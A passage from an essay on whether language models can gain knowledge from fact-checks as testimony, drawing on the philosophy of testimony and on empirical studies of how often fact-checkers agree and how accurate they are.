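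Thomas Reid argued that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in small children and grow with age, but we see the reverse. *Non-reductionists* accordingly hold that we have a default right to believe what people tell us, which we lose only when we have a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two modern arguments for this view. C. A. J. Coady imagines trying to learn a Martian language. He argues that we could never work out what the words meant unless we assumed that Martians mostly use them to say true things, so anyone who understands testimony must already take it to be generally reliable. Tyler Burge argues that an intelligible statement, presented as true, is a sign of a rational source, and that reason is a guide to truth.

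Neither argument applies easily to web text. Graham replies to Coady that honest people with terrible memories could understand one another perfectly and still be wrong about most things. Burge's argument would work just as well in a world full of unreliable speakers, and a content farm's articles are as intelligible as PolitiFact's. More generally, critics complain that a default right to believe what we are told excuses gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines aliens who drop a notebook, apparently in English, reporting that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason either to doubt or to believe the report, and Lackey thinks believing it would be irrational.

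Lackey holds a hybrid view in which the hearer needs only enough reasons to make trust not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. Fricker has proposed a different hybrid, in which adults need positive reasons but young children do not.

### Deferring to an expert

A fact-checker normally knows much more about a claim than the reader does. John Hardwig argued in a 1985 paper on epistemic dependence that if a layperson has good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a conclusion, the layperson has good reason to believe it, even without being able to produce or follow the evidence. A model that has retained only a fact-check's verdict might therefore be justified in deferring to it, so long as the model also has reason to think that the checkers had evidence.

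Experts disagree, however, and in 2001 Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between them. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests or biases, and their track records. A model's training text contains a great deal of all five. But Goldman pointed out that followers who would repeat a guru's opinion whether or not it was true add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. This is a problem for a system that learns by repetition, because a thousand rewritten copies of one PolitiFact article make the verdict much easier to memorize but contain no more evidence than the original.

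Philosophers also disagree about how an authority's word affects the reasons a hearer already has. Linda Zagzebski argues that it replaces them, a view called the *preemptive* account, while Lackey and Katherine Dormandy argue that it is a very strong reason added to the others.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's background information favours a claim at odds of 3 to 1. A checker rates the claim false, and this checker is 20 times as likely to give that rating to a false claim as to a true one. If the model adds the rating to its own reasons, the odds become 3 to 20, a 13 per cent chance that the claim is true. If the rating replaces those reasons, the model starts again from even odds and ends at 1 to 20, or about 5 per cent. Either way, it rejects the claim. But if the model's own reasons favoured the claim at 100 to 1, perhaps because the claim follows from census tables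 that it remembers well, adding the rating would leave odds of 5 to 1 in favour of the claim, while replacement would still give about 5 per cent.

The preemptive account recommends deference, in the sense of giving a source's verdict without weighing the underlying evidence. An evaluator who marks a model down for deferring is rejecting that account, and Lackey gives a decent argument for doing so. She objects that if preemption were right, churchgoers would be justified in believing a normally reliable pastor who told them that women are inherently inferior to men, because they would have to set aside everything they knew to the contrary. But adding a source's verdict to the other evidence risks double counting. The Hawaiian record is part of the basis for PolitiFact's rating, so a model that has read about both shouldn't count them as two separate reasons.

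### Whether a model registers a speaker and has reasons to trust it

Deference requires that the source's verdict produced the model's verdict, but not that the model remembers the source. A newspaper reader knows that somebody is telling them something, whereas a model in training receives passages of text that may not name the publisher. Afterwards the model may retain a verdict on the birthplace claim without connecting it to PolitiFact. Many readers who know where Obama was born also couldn't name the article they learned it from. A model that rejects the claim only out of a habit of rejecting conspiracy theories is not deferring, because no source's verdict on the claim influenced its answer.

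Defenders of the *assurance view* hold that a speaker who tells you something gives you a kind of guarantee, which works because you recognise that the speaker means you to rely on it. PolitiFact's reporters were writing for readers and gave no such guarantee to a model in training. Lackey replies with a case in which your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, who knows your friend as well as you do, overhears. Her belief seems as good as yours, although nobody assured her of anything. A model trained on PolitiFact's archive is in Evelyn's position. Children are also a problem for this view, because most can't recognise intentions about other people's intentions until they are five or six, but they learn from their parents well before that. These objections seem strong enough that the fact-checks not being written for models is a poor reason to deny that models can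 learn from them as people learn from experts.

The model may also have taken the verdict from a copy. Many philosophers hold that a hearer can gain knowledge only from a speaker who has it, and a site that automatically reposts fact-checks has no knowledge to pass on. Lackey's counterexample is a creationist teacher who accurately teaches evolution from the textbook without believing it. Her pupils seem to learn the truth anyway. Those who accept the principle can answer that the real speaker is the school board that set the lesson, and likewise that PolitiFact is the real speaker behind a reposted fact-check. On either account, taking the verdict from an accurate copy is no worse than taking it from PolitiFact.

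A model has much more trouble acquiring reasons for trust. A model trained only on text fails the reductionist requirement almost by definition, because all its evidence for PolitiFact's reliability, such as a good track record or a corrections policy, comes from what people wrote. Coady made a similar complaint about Hume, whose supposedly first-hand evidence included a good deal that other people had told him. James Van Cleve replies that most of us do have evidence of our own. He has personally confirmed thousands of reports, from the existence of the Grand Canyon to the presence of beer in the fridge, and he thinks the number of successful checks matters, not the share of all reports he has checked. His reply doesn't help a text-only model, which has made no first-hand checks.

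One possible way round this problem is that developers also train models on programming and mathematics, where a test or a proof checker marks the answer, so some of what a model learns has faced a check that isn't testimony. But Fricker's point about mixed categories applies here, because the accuracy of what people write about sorting algorithms is very little evidence about the accuracy of what they write about politicians.

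A more promising approach starts from the reports themselves, which a model can access directly. If a dozen outlets with different owners and politics all give Honolulu as the birthplace, the model can register that they agree without first believing any of them. When the outlets worked independently, the best explanation of their agreement is usually that they are right. The agreement is then arguably a reason for trust that doesn't rest on testimony. But this reason is only as strong as the outlets' independence, and a model doesn't have it if it can't tell twelve investigations from one investigation and eleven copies.

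### The reply from young children

Alvin Plantinga describes a five-year-old whose father says that Australia is a large country. The child has no record of the father's remarks on geography to reason from, and simply believes him. If the child now knows something about Australia, then knowledge doesn't require reasons for trust, and a model could do without them too. This is probably the best reply for anyone who wants to count models as hearers.

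Reductionists can reply, as Van Cleve does, by accepting the consequence and saying that small children's beliefs are justified only in a practical sense. Lackey argues that non-reductionists face the difficulty too. Someone too young to appreciate a reason for trust is presumably also too young to appreciate a reason for doubt, yet even non-reductionists deny knowledge to a hearer who has an undefeated defeater. One response to Lackey is that children have no duty to look for defeaters. Goldberg responds that other people look for defeaters on their behalf. Parents screen what a child hears and correct what gets through, so the parents do part of the thinking that turns the child's belief into knowledge.

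Goldberg's idea fits language models well, because developers filter the training text and adjust the model afterwards. But parents can step in when a neighbour tells a lie, whereas developers mostly filter by site or by type of text. Nobody reads more than a tiny part of the training text, so a false article on a respectable site will usually get through the filters.

Unlike young children, current models can explain at length why a birth record is better evidence than an anonymous post, but they have none of a child's first-hand experience. So the excuse we make for children extends to models if the reason for it is that children haven't had the chance to check, but not if the reason is that they can't handle reasons. Fricker's exemption is for a phase that children grow out of, and it would be odd to apply it permanently to a system that adults consult about politics.

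### Defeaters and belief

Lackey's example of a bad hearer is Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. Kevin is moving to Brooklyn and tells Quinn so. Quinn believes him, but he would have done so even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was lying, and Lackey concludes that Quinn doesn't know that Kevin is moving. A model that repeated PolitiFact's ratings regardless of the evidence against them would be a bad hearer in the same way.

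A model can encounter a defeater during training or in conversation. In training, a mistaken verdict that appears a thousand times may well influence the model more than a single notice withdrawing it. In conversation, a user might show that the reporter invented the interview behind a rating. A good hearer would then put less weight on the rating, but might not change its judgment of the claim, since there may be other evidence. It would not put less weight on the rating just because a user sounded doubtful.

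*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested whether models' confidence responds to evidence as probability theory requires. Models gave low confidence when the evidence was irrelevant, but they favoured "golden" evidence, the kind that annotators attach to items in a dataset, and departed from the theory in how they handled different degrees of irrelevance. Confidence that changes with evidence is a first step, but it doesn't show that a model would respond if a source lost its credibility. Testing that requires experiments that vary the source.

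All of this assumes that the model has a belief for the defeater to act on. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give arguments on both sides. They first defend the idea that a language model is a tool for passing on text, like a photocopier or a library. An obvious objection is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald answer that a new sentence can have *derivative* meaning, inherited from human writing. For example, a program that swaps the names in sentences might turn a line about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The result is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of what people wrote. Similarly, whether a language model produces intelligible text or gibberish depends on which of the two it was trained on.

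They also asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", a French revolutionary whom readers can identify as Robespierre. Presumably no human had used the name that way, so its reference can't come from the training text. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. According to *interpretationism*, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives that theory some credence should count such cases as evidence that models have beliefs.

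An interpretationist can apply the same test to the birthplace claim. If a model rejects the sentence about Kenya, says that Obama was a citizen from birth and puts Honolulu in his biography, a belief about his birthplace explains all three answers. If it rejects the sentence but puts Kenya in the biography, a belief explains much less. *The Polite Liar* (2025) offers evaluators a way to avoid the issue, since it denies that models have beliefs but still judges their outputs as claims to knowledge. On this view, a model that says a package will arrive on Tuesday, without access to tracking data, has made an unjustified assertion. This approach works for scoring answers, but it doesn't help decide whether a model is a hearer, because a hearer has to end up believing something, or at least being in a state that plays the same role.

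### What survives training

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, focuses on error correction. He uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, for any pattern of support that makes correct answers likely to hold up in nearby cases. He assesses an *arrangement*, meaning the model plus any records, tools and reviewers active for the task. An answer is *answerable* to the facts to the extent that a mismatch with them can affect what the arrangement produces or accepts. For example, a laboratory instrument and a chatbot might both report that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. The instrument's figure is strongly answerable because calibration checks would expose an error. The chatbot's is only weakly answerable if the model wrote it because such numbers are typical of lab reports.

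Corrections can affect a model's answer in two ways. An answer has *derivative answerability* if people corrected errors before training and the effects of their corrections survive in the model. It has *live answerability* if a new mismatch between the answer and the facts can affect the answer now. A model's rejection of the birthplace claim can be derivatively answerable, because reporters checked the records and the model learned from what they wrote. Judging the governor's claim about unemployment requires live answerability, which something like a web search could supply.

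Even a live connection to the facts may not be enough to put errors right. For what Reynolds calls *corrective control*, five things have to hold along the same path:

- changes in the facts reach the arrangement;
- the arrangement can register a mismatch;
- the check doesn't simply repeat the original error;
- the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response;
- the response improves the answer in time.

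A thermometer with an accurate drift alarm lacks the last of these five if everyone ignores the alarm. A user who pastes a retraction into a chat may supply all five, but only for that conversation, so the next user gets the old answer.

The most useful part for fact-checks is a condition on derivative answerability, which requires that the corrections behind the training text were aimed at the facts and that their effects survive selection and training. Reynolds uses propaganda as a counterexample to show that the text's influence on the model isn't enough. Propagandists constantly correct one another, and their output can affect a model as lastingly as a scientific literature does. But they correct departures from the party line, or lines that fail to persuade, so a model trained on their work inherits the results of many corrections, none of which need have made it more accurate.

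The condition explains why the amount of coverage alone is a bad guide to whether a model's rejection of a claim tracks the truth. Two claims might each have a thousand rebuttals in the training text. Reporters investigated the first by looking for records and would have published whatever they found, while partisan sites covered the second by keeping whichever version their readers shared most. The model may reject both claims with equal confidence, but only its rejection of the first comes from a process that the facts could have corrected.

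A similar problem can arise later in training, when developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers. Reynolds holds that this corrects factual errors only if the raters base their judgments on something like records or test results. If they just prefer to see conspiracy theories rejected, the model learns that preference. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a firm rejection came from fact-checks.

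The condition is difficult to check from the outside, because both kinds of training lead to the same answer whenever the popular answer is also true. Telling them apart requires claims where an outlet's audience preferred a false answer, such as one whose rebuttal annoyed most of the outlet's readers.

Lederman and Mahowald's account of derivative meaning requires only that a model preserve the intelligibility of its training text, and "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is intelligible even though it is false. Reynolds's account of derivative answerability also requires that the model preserve the effects of factual correction. He predicts that training will preserve general patterns of testimony better than the identity of sources, exact quotations or defeaters. If so, models will be worst at preserving the information a good hearer needs to reconsider a source. Reynolds proposes experiments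 to test his account but does not report any.

Reynolds stops short of calling a model a hearer. He says it inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing", because it takes no part in the current exchange, neither trusting a speaker under the usual norms nor taking responsibility as a speaker. How much this matters depends on the theory of testimony, and on the assurance view the lack of standing is decisive. But if Evelyn can learn by eavesdropping, someone can gain knowledge from a conversation without any standing in it. Reynolds's condition about correction seems a better test than his denial of standing, since the condition separates good sources from bad ones and the denial applies equally to both.

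### The charge of indifference to truth

Reynolds also answers a blunter charge from Michael Hicks and two colleagues, who argued in 2024 that ChatGPT and similar systems produce bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that a model without intentions cannot intend to tell the truth, and that if a model does have intentions, its design suggests it aims to sound like a person rather than to be accurate. They conclude that in either case the model is indifferent to truth, even when it happens to be right.

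Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts part of this. Fisher says a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Models can do this, but suitable guardrails can prevent it, so the charge has to be argued separately for each model. Reynolds thinks the trouble with a made-up citation is that facts about the library catalogue had no way to affect it, rather than the model's attitude toward truth. The remedy, on this view, is to give those facts a way to affect what the model writes.

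For the birthplace claim, Reynolds seems to be right. The reporters who looked for the Hawaiian record cared about the truth, and their care can shape a model's answer whether or not the model cares about anything, just as a thermometer can track the temperature without caring about it. The charge of indifference is stronger against the model as a judge of sources. A system built only to continue text seems to have no reason to prefer a careful source to a popular one, except where careful sources help it predict the text.

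### Which conditions depend on the theory

Some philosophers make motive part of knowledge, and their view is popular. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how far they agreed with five definitions of knowledge. One definition required a true belief to come from intellectual virtue, which the researchers interpret for a model as being motivated only by truthfulness. Of the philosophers, 62 per cent agreed with this definition and 47 per cent with justified true belief. Among the computer scientists, 57 per cent agreed with each. Nozick's tracking conditions were not among the five definitions.

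The survey also asked whether language models know things.

| | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do models know now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could models know in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

Both groups were more willing to say yes in theory than in practice, so some of the resistance was to the models of the time, which were much weaker than today's. The sample is small, and nobody asked about testimony in particular. Still, the results are a reason not to treat "models can't know anything" as settled expert opinion.

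Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge, as Fierro and colleagues show with a small model, Llama-3-8B. It generated the answers that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. The model doesn't count as knowing that platypuses are mammals under the strictest definition of belief, which requires consistency with everything that follows from the belief, but it does under a definition that requires only justification, because it could produce a correct step-by-step explanation. The first definition is perhaps too strict, since many people would give the same three answers if asked quickly.

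One way to pass their proposed test for justification is to trace the model's belief to training text that unambiguously states it. Finding PolitiFact's article in the training data would therefore count in the model's favour, although someone auditing a benchmark for contamination would count it against the test item. Both can be right, because a fact the model knows can still make a poor test item.

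Experiments on a model won't settle whether a hearer needs non-testimonial reasons to trust a speaker, whether the speaker must have meant to address the hearer, whether knowledge requires a love of truth, or whether behaving in a way that a belief would explain is enough to have that belief. A strict reductionist, who thinks the hearer needs such reasons, will deny that a text-only model knows where Obama comes from, however well it performs. A non-reductionist could easily allow that it knows this if they are also an interpretationist, who thinks the behaviour is enough for belief.

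Reductionists and non-reductionists agree that an undefeated defeater destroys a hearer's justification, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody in the debate thinks justification from testimony is immune to defeat. So on any of the main theories, a model isn't learning from fact-checkers as a sensible person does if it would repeat a rating just as confidently after learning that the reporter had made it up, with no other evidence for it. An evaluator can test this without first choosing between the two views. Lackey's hybrid view and some reliabilist views also require that the fact-checkers actually be reliable.

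## Judging how reliable fact-checks are as a source

A model that defers to fact-checkers will repeat their mistakes, so how often it wrongly rejects true claims depends partly on the checkers' own error rate on true claims (*e* in the earlier formula). Measuring that rate directly would require an independent list of which political claims are true, and compiling one would itself mean checking facts. Most researchers have therefore measured whether different organisations give the same verdict on the same claim, which is easier.

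### How often fact-checkers agree

The highest figures for agreement between fact-checkers come from campaign advertisements. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* compares FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker on advertisements from 2008 and 2012. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies with lower figures, one by Lim on PolitiFact and the Post and one by Lelo on Brazil's 2022 election. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used software to pair claims from PolitiFact and Snopes.

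| Fact-checkers compared | Overlapping checks | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Post, on 2008 and 2012 advertisements | 150 | about 98% |
| PolitiFact and the Post, 2013–2016 | 77 | 64% |
| PolitiFact and Snopes, 2016–2022 | 749 | 70% |
| Five Brazilian organisations, 2022 | 142 | 68% |

Much of the variation comes from what the researchers count as agreement. Lee and colleagues checked their 228 disagreements by hand and concluded that only one was a real contradiction, about whom the politician Ben Carson meant by "anyone" in a column on voter fraud. In 98 cases Snopes had used a label that PolitiFact lacks, such as "Miscaptioned" or "Scam". In 57 the software had paired different claims, for example that five people died in the Capitol riot (true) and that only one did (false). In another 59 the two sites differed in focus, and in 13 Snopes had found a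 claim unproven where PolitiFact called it false.

The figure of one contradiction in 749 probably overstates how well Snopes and PolitiFact agree. Both denied that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21 per cent pay rise, but Snopes rated the claim "False" and PolitiFact "Mostly False", because office budgets had gone up. Lee and colleagues count this as a difference of focus, though others might call it a mild disagreement. The appendix, *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement*, also describes a hand check of only the disagreements. The software may have paired different claims among the 521 agreements too, and two unrelated claims will often both be rated "False" simply because most claims are.

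Still, direct contradictions between fact-checkers seem to be rare. *In live presidential debate coverage, fact-checkers draw similar conclusions* (Tucker, 2016) covers seven newsrooms' fact-checks of one debate. The newsrooms checked 81 claims in total and nearly always agreed on the 24 that more than one of them had checked.

Agreement is much weaker on *how* false a statement is. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the Washington Post's and PolitiFact's ratings of Donald Trump's statements as president. The Post's ratings run from one "Pinocchio", for shading the facts, to four, for "whoppers". Across 109 statements, the correlation between the two organisations' ratings was only 0.45, where 1 would be perfect. They agreed almost completely on statements that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire", but the Pinocchios for "Half True" statements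 looked random.

Fact-checkers have to find the facts to rate any statement, but for a half-truth they also have to decide how much credit the true part deserves. Trump said he had won awards for environmental protection, and he had received one for donating land in New York State after failing to build a golf course there. The Washington Post gave the statement four Pinocchios and PolitiFact rated it "Half True", although they didn't disagree about the award. The limits of the scale also matter, because a small difference in how severely checkers judge can move a middle rating up or down but the lowest rating only up.

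Vague wording causes similar trouble for other experts. In *NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI news reporting, experts verifying claims reached an agreement score of only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One claim was that "most states" openly criticise the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure, and experts could reasonably differ over how many states that requires. Whole articles are even harder to judge. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers researched 207 articles. Their ratings correlated with one another no better than their average rating correlated with the average rating from a small, politically balanced group of laypeople who had read only the headline and opening.

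An evaluator can put a good deal of trust in a "Pants on Fire" rating as an answer key, but shouldn't mark a model right or wrong based on whether it calls a claim "Half True" or "Mostly False."

### Whether agreement shows accuracy

Fact-checkers could agree with each other and all be wrong. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that fact-checkers give a single verdict to statements containing several facts and rate predictions about events that have not happened yet. They traced both practices to an assumption that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation, which implies that a politician who contradicts the facts as the checkers see them must be lying. A scale with middle ratings partly answers the first objection, but a rating of "Half True" doesn't by itself show a reader or a model which part of the statement is true.

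In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler had taken examples from outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently, and had not quantified some of their criticisms. Amazeen's own study of advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns found fact-checkers highly consistent. But in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, Uscinski (2015) answered that shared political biases would explain the consistency just as well as shared access to the truth. Uscinski also complained that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about the future or about what causes social and economic change.

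That last complaint has some support. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Marietta and two co-authors, in which three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the national debt.

The logical point about agreement is right, and it applies to machines too. *Fact-check?* (2026) compares verdicts by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, with those of another AI system, Perplexity. Among the posts that Perplexity could resolve, it confirmed 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of Grok's "false" ones. According to the paper, these rates overstate Grok's accuracy wherever both systems err in the same direction.

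However, shared political bias doesn't explain the pattern of agreement well. Fact-checkers agree least on half-truths. If shared bias were producing the agreement, they should agree quite well on these claims, because bias can affect a rating most when the facts leave it open. Fact-checkers could still share a bias in choosing claims, or a mistaken belief held by everyone they consult.

Markowitz and colleagues also tried to test the accuracy of fact-checks more directly. The four researchers separately investigated ten statements without using any published fact-checks. They agreed unanimously on eight, and on the other two a single researcher preferred "uncertain" to "false". Their results matched the published verdicts, but ten statements is a small sample, and four academics may share biases with journalists.

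*The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* (Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad, 2024) extends the criticism to researchers who use fact-checks as a measure of truth. Uscinski and colleagues recommend phrases such as "disputed by fact-checkers" instead of "false". That seems too cautious for the birthplace claim, which concerns a single recorded event, but sensible for a claim about what caused inflation. An evaluator could reasonably use "false" only for claims that a record can settle.

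### Which claims get checked

Fact-checkers look for claims that sound wrong and that many people will hear. According to Markowitz and colleagues, PolitiFact asks whether a statement contains a verifiable fact, whether it seems misleading, whether it is significant, whether others are likely to repeat it and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true. FactCheck.org typically drops a claim once it appears to be true, so some claims its staff find true never become articles. In Lee and colleagues' data, only 11 per cent of PolitiFact's articles rated a claim "True" or "Mostly True", compared with 29 per cent at Snopes.

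An archive made mostly of negative verdicts contains little evidence about *e*, because that rate concerns true claims. In a rare check, Markowitz and colleagues searched the Post's database of more than 30,000 false or misleading statements for 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated "True" or "Mostly True", and found one of them. This is encouraging, but they searched only for verbatim matches, and the Post may never have examined some of the other 63. The search also couldn't detect a true statement that both organisations had wrongly called false.

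Most claims get no fact-check. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* counted 976 articles by state and local fact-checkers in 2022, up to election day. The articles covered more than 1,300 claims, but thousands more went unchecked. So a model has no reason to treat the lack of a rebuttal as a sign that a claim is true.

Few claims are fact-checked more than once. Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, gathered about 250,000 fact-checks in 95 languages and found that 11.7 per cent of claims had more than one. They point out that fact-checkers concentrate on high-profile viral claims. Altuncu and colleagues collected 118,112 English-language claims from 39 organisations and found only 2,977 distinct claims that more than one organisation had covered. The birthplace claim, rebutted for well over a decade,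 is very unusual.

Politicians add to the imbalance by repeating claims. *Combating Repeated Lies* (Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche, 2024) examined 1,204 fact-checks of political statements by the Spanish organisation Newtral. Of these, 299, or 24.8 per cent, concerned repeated claims, which came up 3.7 times each on average. Usually a different politician repeated the claim, often one from the same party. The real rate of repetition is probably higher, because Newtral normally answers a near-identical repetition by posting a link to its old article. In the United States, the Post found that Trump had made one false claim 493 times.

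Larraz and colleagues define repetition broadly. For example, they count statements about how many Spanish companies had closed as one claim, although one politician said 100,000 and another, two months later, said 207,000. Only 52.4 per cent of the fact-checks of repeated claims kept the same rating. Some ratings changed because a politician had altered a number or added another assertion. A model that has learned only that "the claim about closed companies" is false could therefore reject a later version that is accurate. To measure coverage, an evaluator should count fact-checks of the exact claim, including its number and date, rather than fact-checks of the topic.

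### How coverage differs by party

Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, analysed 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes checked between 2008 and 2023. Their results differed depending on whether they looked at who made a statement or whom it mentioned.

PolitiFact checked Republican politicians more often than Democratic ones. Of the 13,693 statements by politicians that it checked, Republicans made 8,053 (59 per cent) and Democrats 5,640. But across both sites, almost equal numbers of statements mainly mentioned Democrats (4,455) and Republicans (4,403).

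Chuai and colleagues report that the odds of mentioning Democrats were 88.1 per cent higher for statements rated false than for those rated true, while the odds of mentioning Republicans were 26.5 per cent lower. Because these are odds, the first figure somewhat overstates the difference in likelihood. If 10 per cent of true statements mentioned Democrats, about 17 per cent of false ones would, not 19. The researchers counted "Half True" as false, but leaving out mixed ratings didn't change the pattern. They also found that false statements expressed more anger, contempt and disgust, and that false statements about politicians tended to favour Republicans. Attacks on Democrats, like the birthplace claim, fit this description well.

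Fact-checkers may find more falsehoods on the right because they look harder for them there, or because the right spreads more viral falsehoods, in which case a neutral checker would also find more there. Chuai and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations without a representative sample of all the misinformation in circulation. They cite earlier research in support of the second, but note that many studies in this field, including some of those they cite, rely on fact-checkers' verdicts to decide what is false. Critics can fairly object that this is circular.

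Individual politicians also distort the totals. The checked statements mentioned Trump more often than any other politician, and the Post set out to record all his false statements in office. Markowitz and colleagues found 78 entries for Joe Biden's first hundred days, far fewer than for Trump's, although the same team used the same procedure for both. Either explanation could account for that gap.

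Uneven coverage confounds a comparison of how strictly a model treats the two parties, whatever the cause. The cause also has little bearing on whether a given verdict is correct, since a fact-checker who checked only Republicans could still get every verdict right. Chuai and colleagues didn't count how many articles each claim received, so an evaluator would have to measure coverage for the claims in the test.

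### Many fact-checks or one inquiry

Copies of a fact-check add no evidence to the original, whereas separate investigations can add a great deal.

Suppose a fact-checker always rates false claims "false", but also gives that rating to 5 per cent of true ones. One "false" verdict then multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 1 / 0.05, or 20. If three such checkers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three wrongly reject a true claim is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.000125, so their three verdicts together multiply the odds by 8,000. But if the second and third checkers copied the first, the factor is still 20.

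Now suppose that all three investigate, and each still wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true claims, but the same document misleads all of them about 2 per cent of true claims. They will then all be wrong at once about slightly more than 2 per cent of true claims, and the factor falls from 8,000 to about 50. Adding more checkers who rely on that document could never raise it above 50.

Real fact-checkers probably fall somewhere between working independently and copying one another. The American Press Institute notes that they willingly link to and cite one another's reporting, and PolitiFact's reporters routinely read earlier fact-checks. Roberts and Koliska (2025) add in *The toll of fighting misinformation* that fact-checking organisations around the world increasingly share norms and ways of establishing facts. Using the same methods could lead them to make the same mistake even if none of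 them copied another.

But a fact-checker can cite an earlier fact-check without adopting its verdict. In April 2021, Snopes gave an "Unproven" rating to the claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact cited the Snopes article but rated the claim "False".

For the birthplace claim, almost every fact-check depends on the records of Hawaii's health department. The two newspaper notices are not fully independent of those records, because both papers took their birth announcements from the department's lists. The notices are still evidence against a later forgery, since a forger in 2008 could not have put a notice into a newspaper from 1961. But if the department had made a mistake in 1961, the record and both notices would have repeated it. It is therefore better to judge the evidence for a verdict by counting separate records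 and witnesses than by counting fact-checks.

### Verdicts that changed

The best-known withdrawn verdict concerns the origin of the coronavirus. In September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan said on Fox News that the virus was man-made in a laboratory. PolitiFact rated the claim "Pants on Fire", relying partly on researchers who said that nobody could have manipulated the virus. In May 2021 PolitiFact removed the fact-check from its database, explaining that the researchers' assertion was now more widely disputed. It now considered Yan's claim unsupported by the evidence and in dispute.

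No decisive evidence about the virus had appeared in between, but the confidence PolitiFact could place in its experts had changed. If the virus had been man-made, the same experts might well have said the same things in September 2020, and PolitiFact would have published the same rating. A model that deferred to the rating would therefore have held an insensitive belief, even if it was true. Additional fact-checks could not have corrected this kind of shared mistake if the fact-checkers had consulted the same experts.

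The rating also covered less than many readers assumed. Yan claimed that scientists had *made* the virus. Someone can consistently reject that claim and accept that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory where scientists were studying it. A model that has retained only a link between "laboratory" and "false" would reject both claims. And an evaluator who had copied PolitiFact's archive into an answer key in early 2021 would mark a model wrong for calling Yan's claim unproven, which is close to the position PolitiFact later took.

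In an older case, Barack Obama said during the 2008 campaign that people who liked their health insurance could keep it under his plan. PolitiFact rated this "True" as a description of what he was proposing. In 2009, with bills before Congress, it rated a similar statement "Half True". In 2013, after insurers had sent cancellation notices to millions of people, PolitiFact named the promise its "Lie of the Year".

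Here the facts did change, because in 2008 there was no law to check. Rating the statement "True" then came close to judging a prediction as if it were already accurate or inaccurate, a practice Uscinski and Butler criticised. A model could have learned all three verdicts without the dates needed to make sense of them.

Two famous cases are not enough to estimate how often fact-checkers are wrong. But an evaluator can often recognise the risk from the article, because a verdict based on a forecast or on expert opinion about an open question is much more likely to change than one based on a birth record.

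## Finding out whether an answer rests on a memorized fact-check

A model inherits a fact-checker's mistakes only if its answers come from the fact-checker. When a model rejects the birthplace claim, its answer might come from PolitiFact's article, from a biography that never mentions the controversy, or from a general tendency to reject such stories. Evaluators have several methods for distinguishing these sources. The easiest method gives the weakest evidence, and even the strongest usually detects something broader than the memory of a fact-check.

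### Comparing claims from before and after the training cutoff

A model cannot have memorized a fact-check published after its training cutoff. If memorized fact-checks account for much of a model's accuracy, that accuracy should be lower on claims made after the cutoff. Comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff requires only the date of each claim, so it works on models whose developers keep the training data secret, but it has produced conflicting results.

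In *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, Quelle and Bovet (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fact-check 3,000 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2022. The models' training data ended in September 2021. Without web access, both models did better on more recent claims, and neither showed a sudden drop at the cutoff. Quelle and Bovet suggest that OpenAI's later training on human feedback may have added newer knowledge. The result isn't decisive, because the main line in their graph is a yearly rolling average, which would make a sudden drop look gradual, and the claims stop in 2022, soon after the cutoff.

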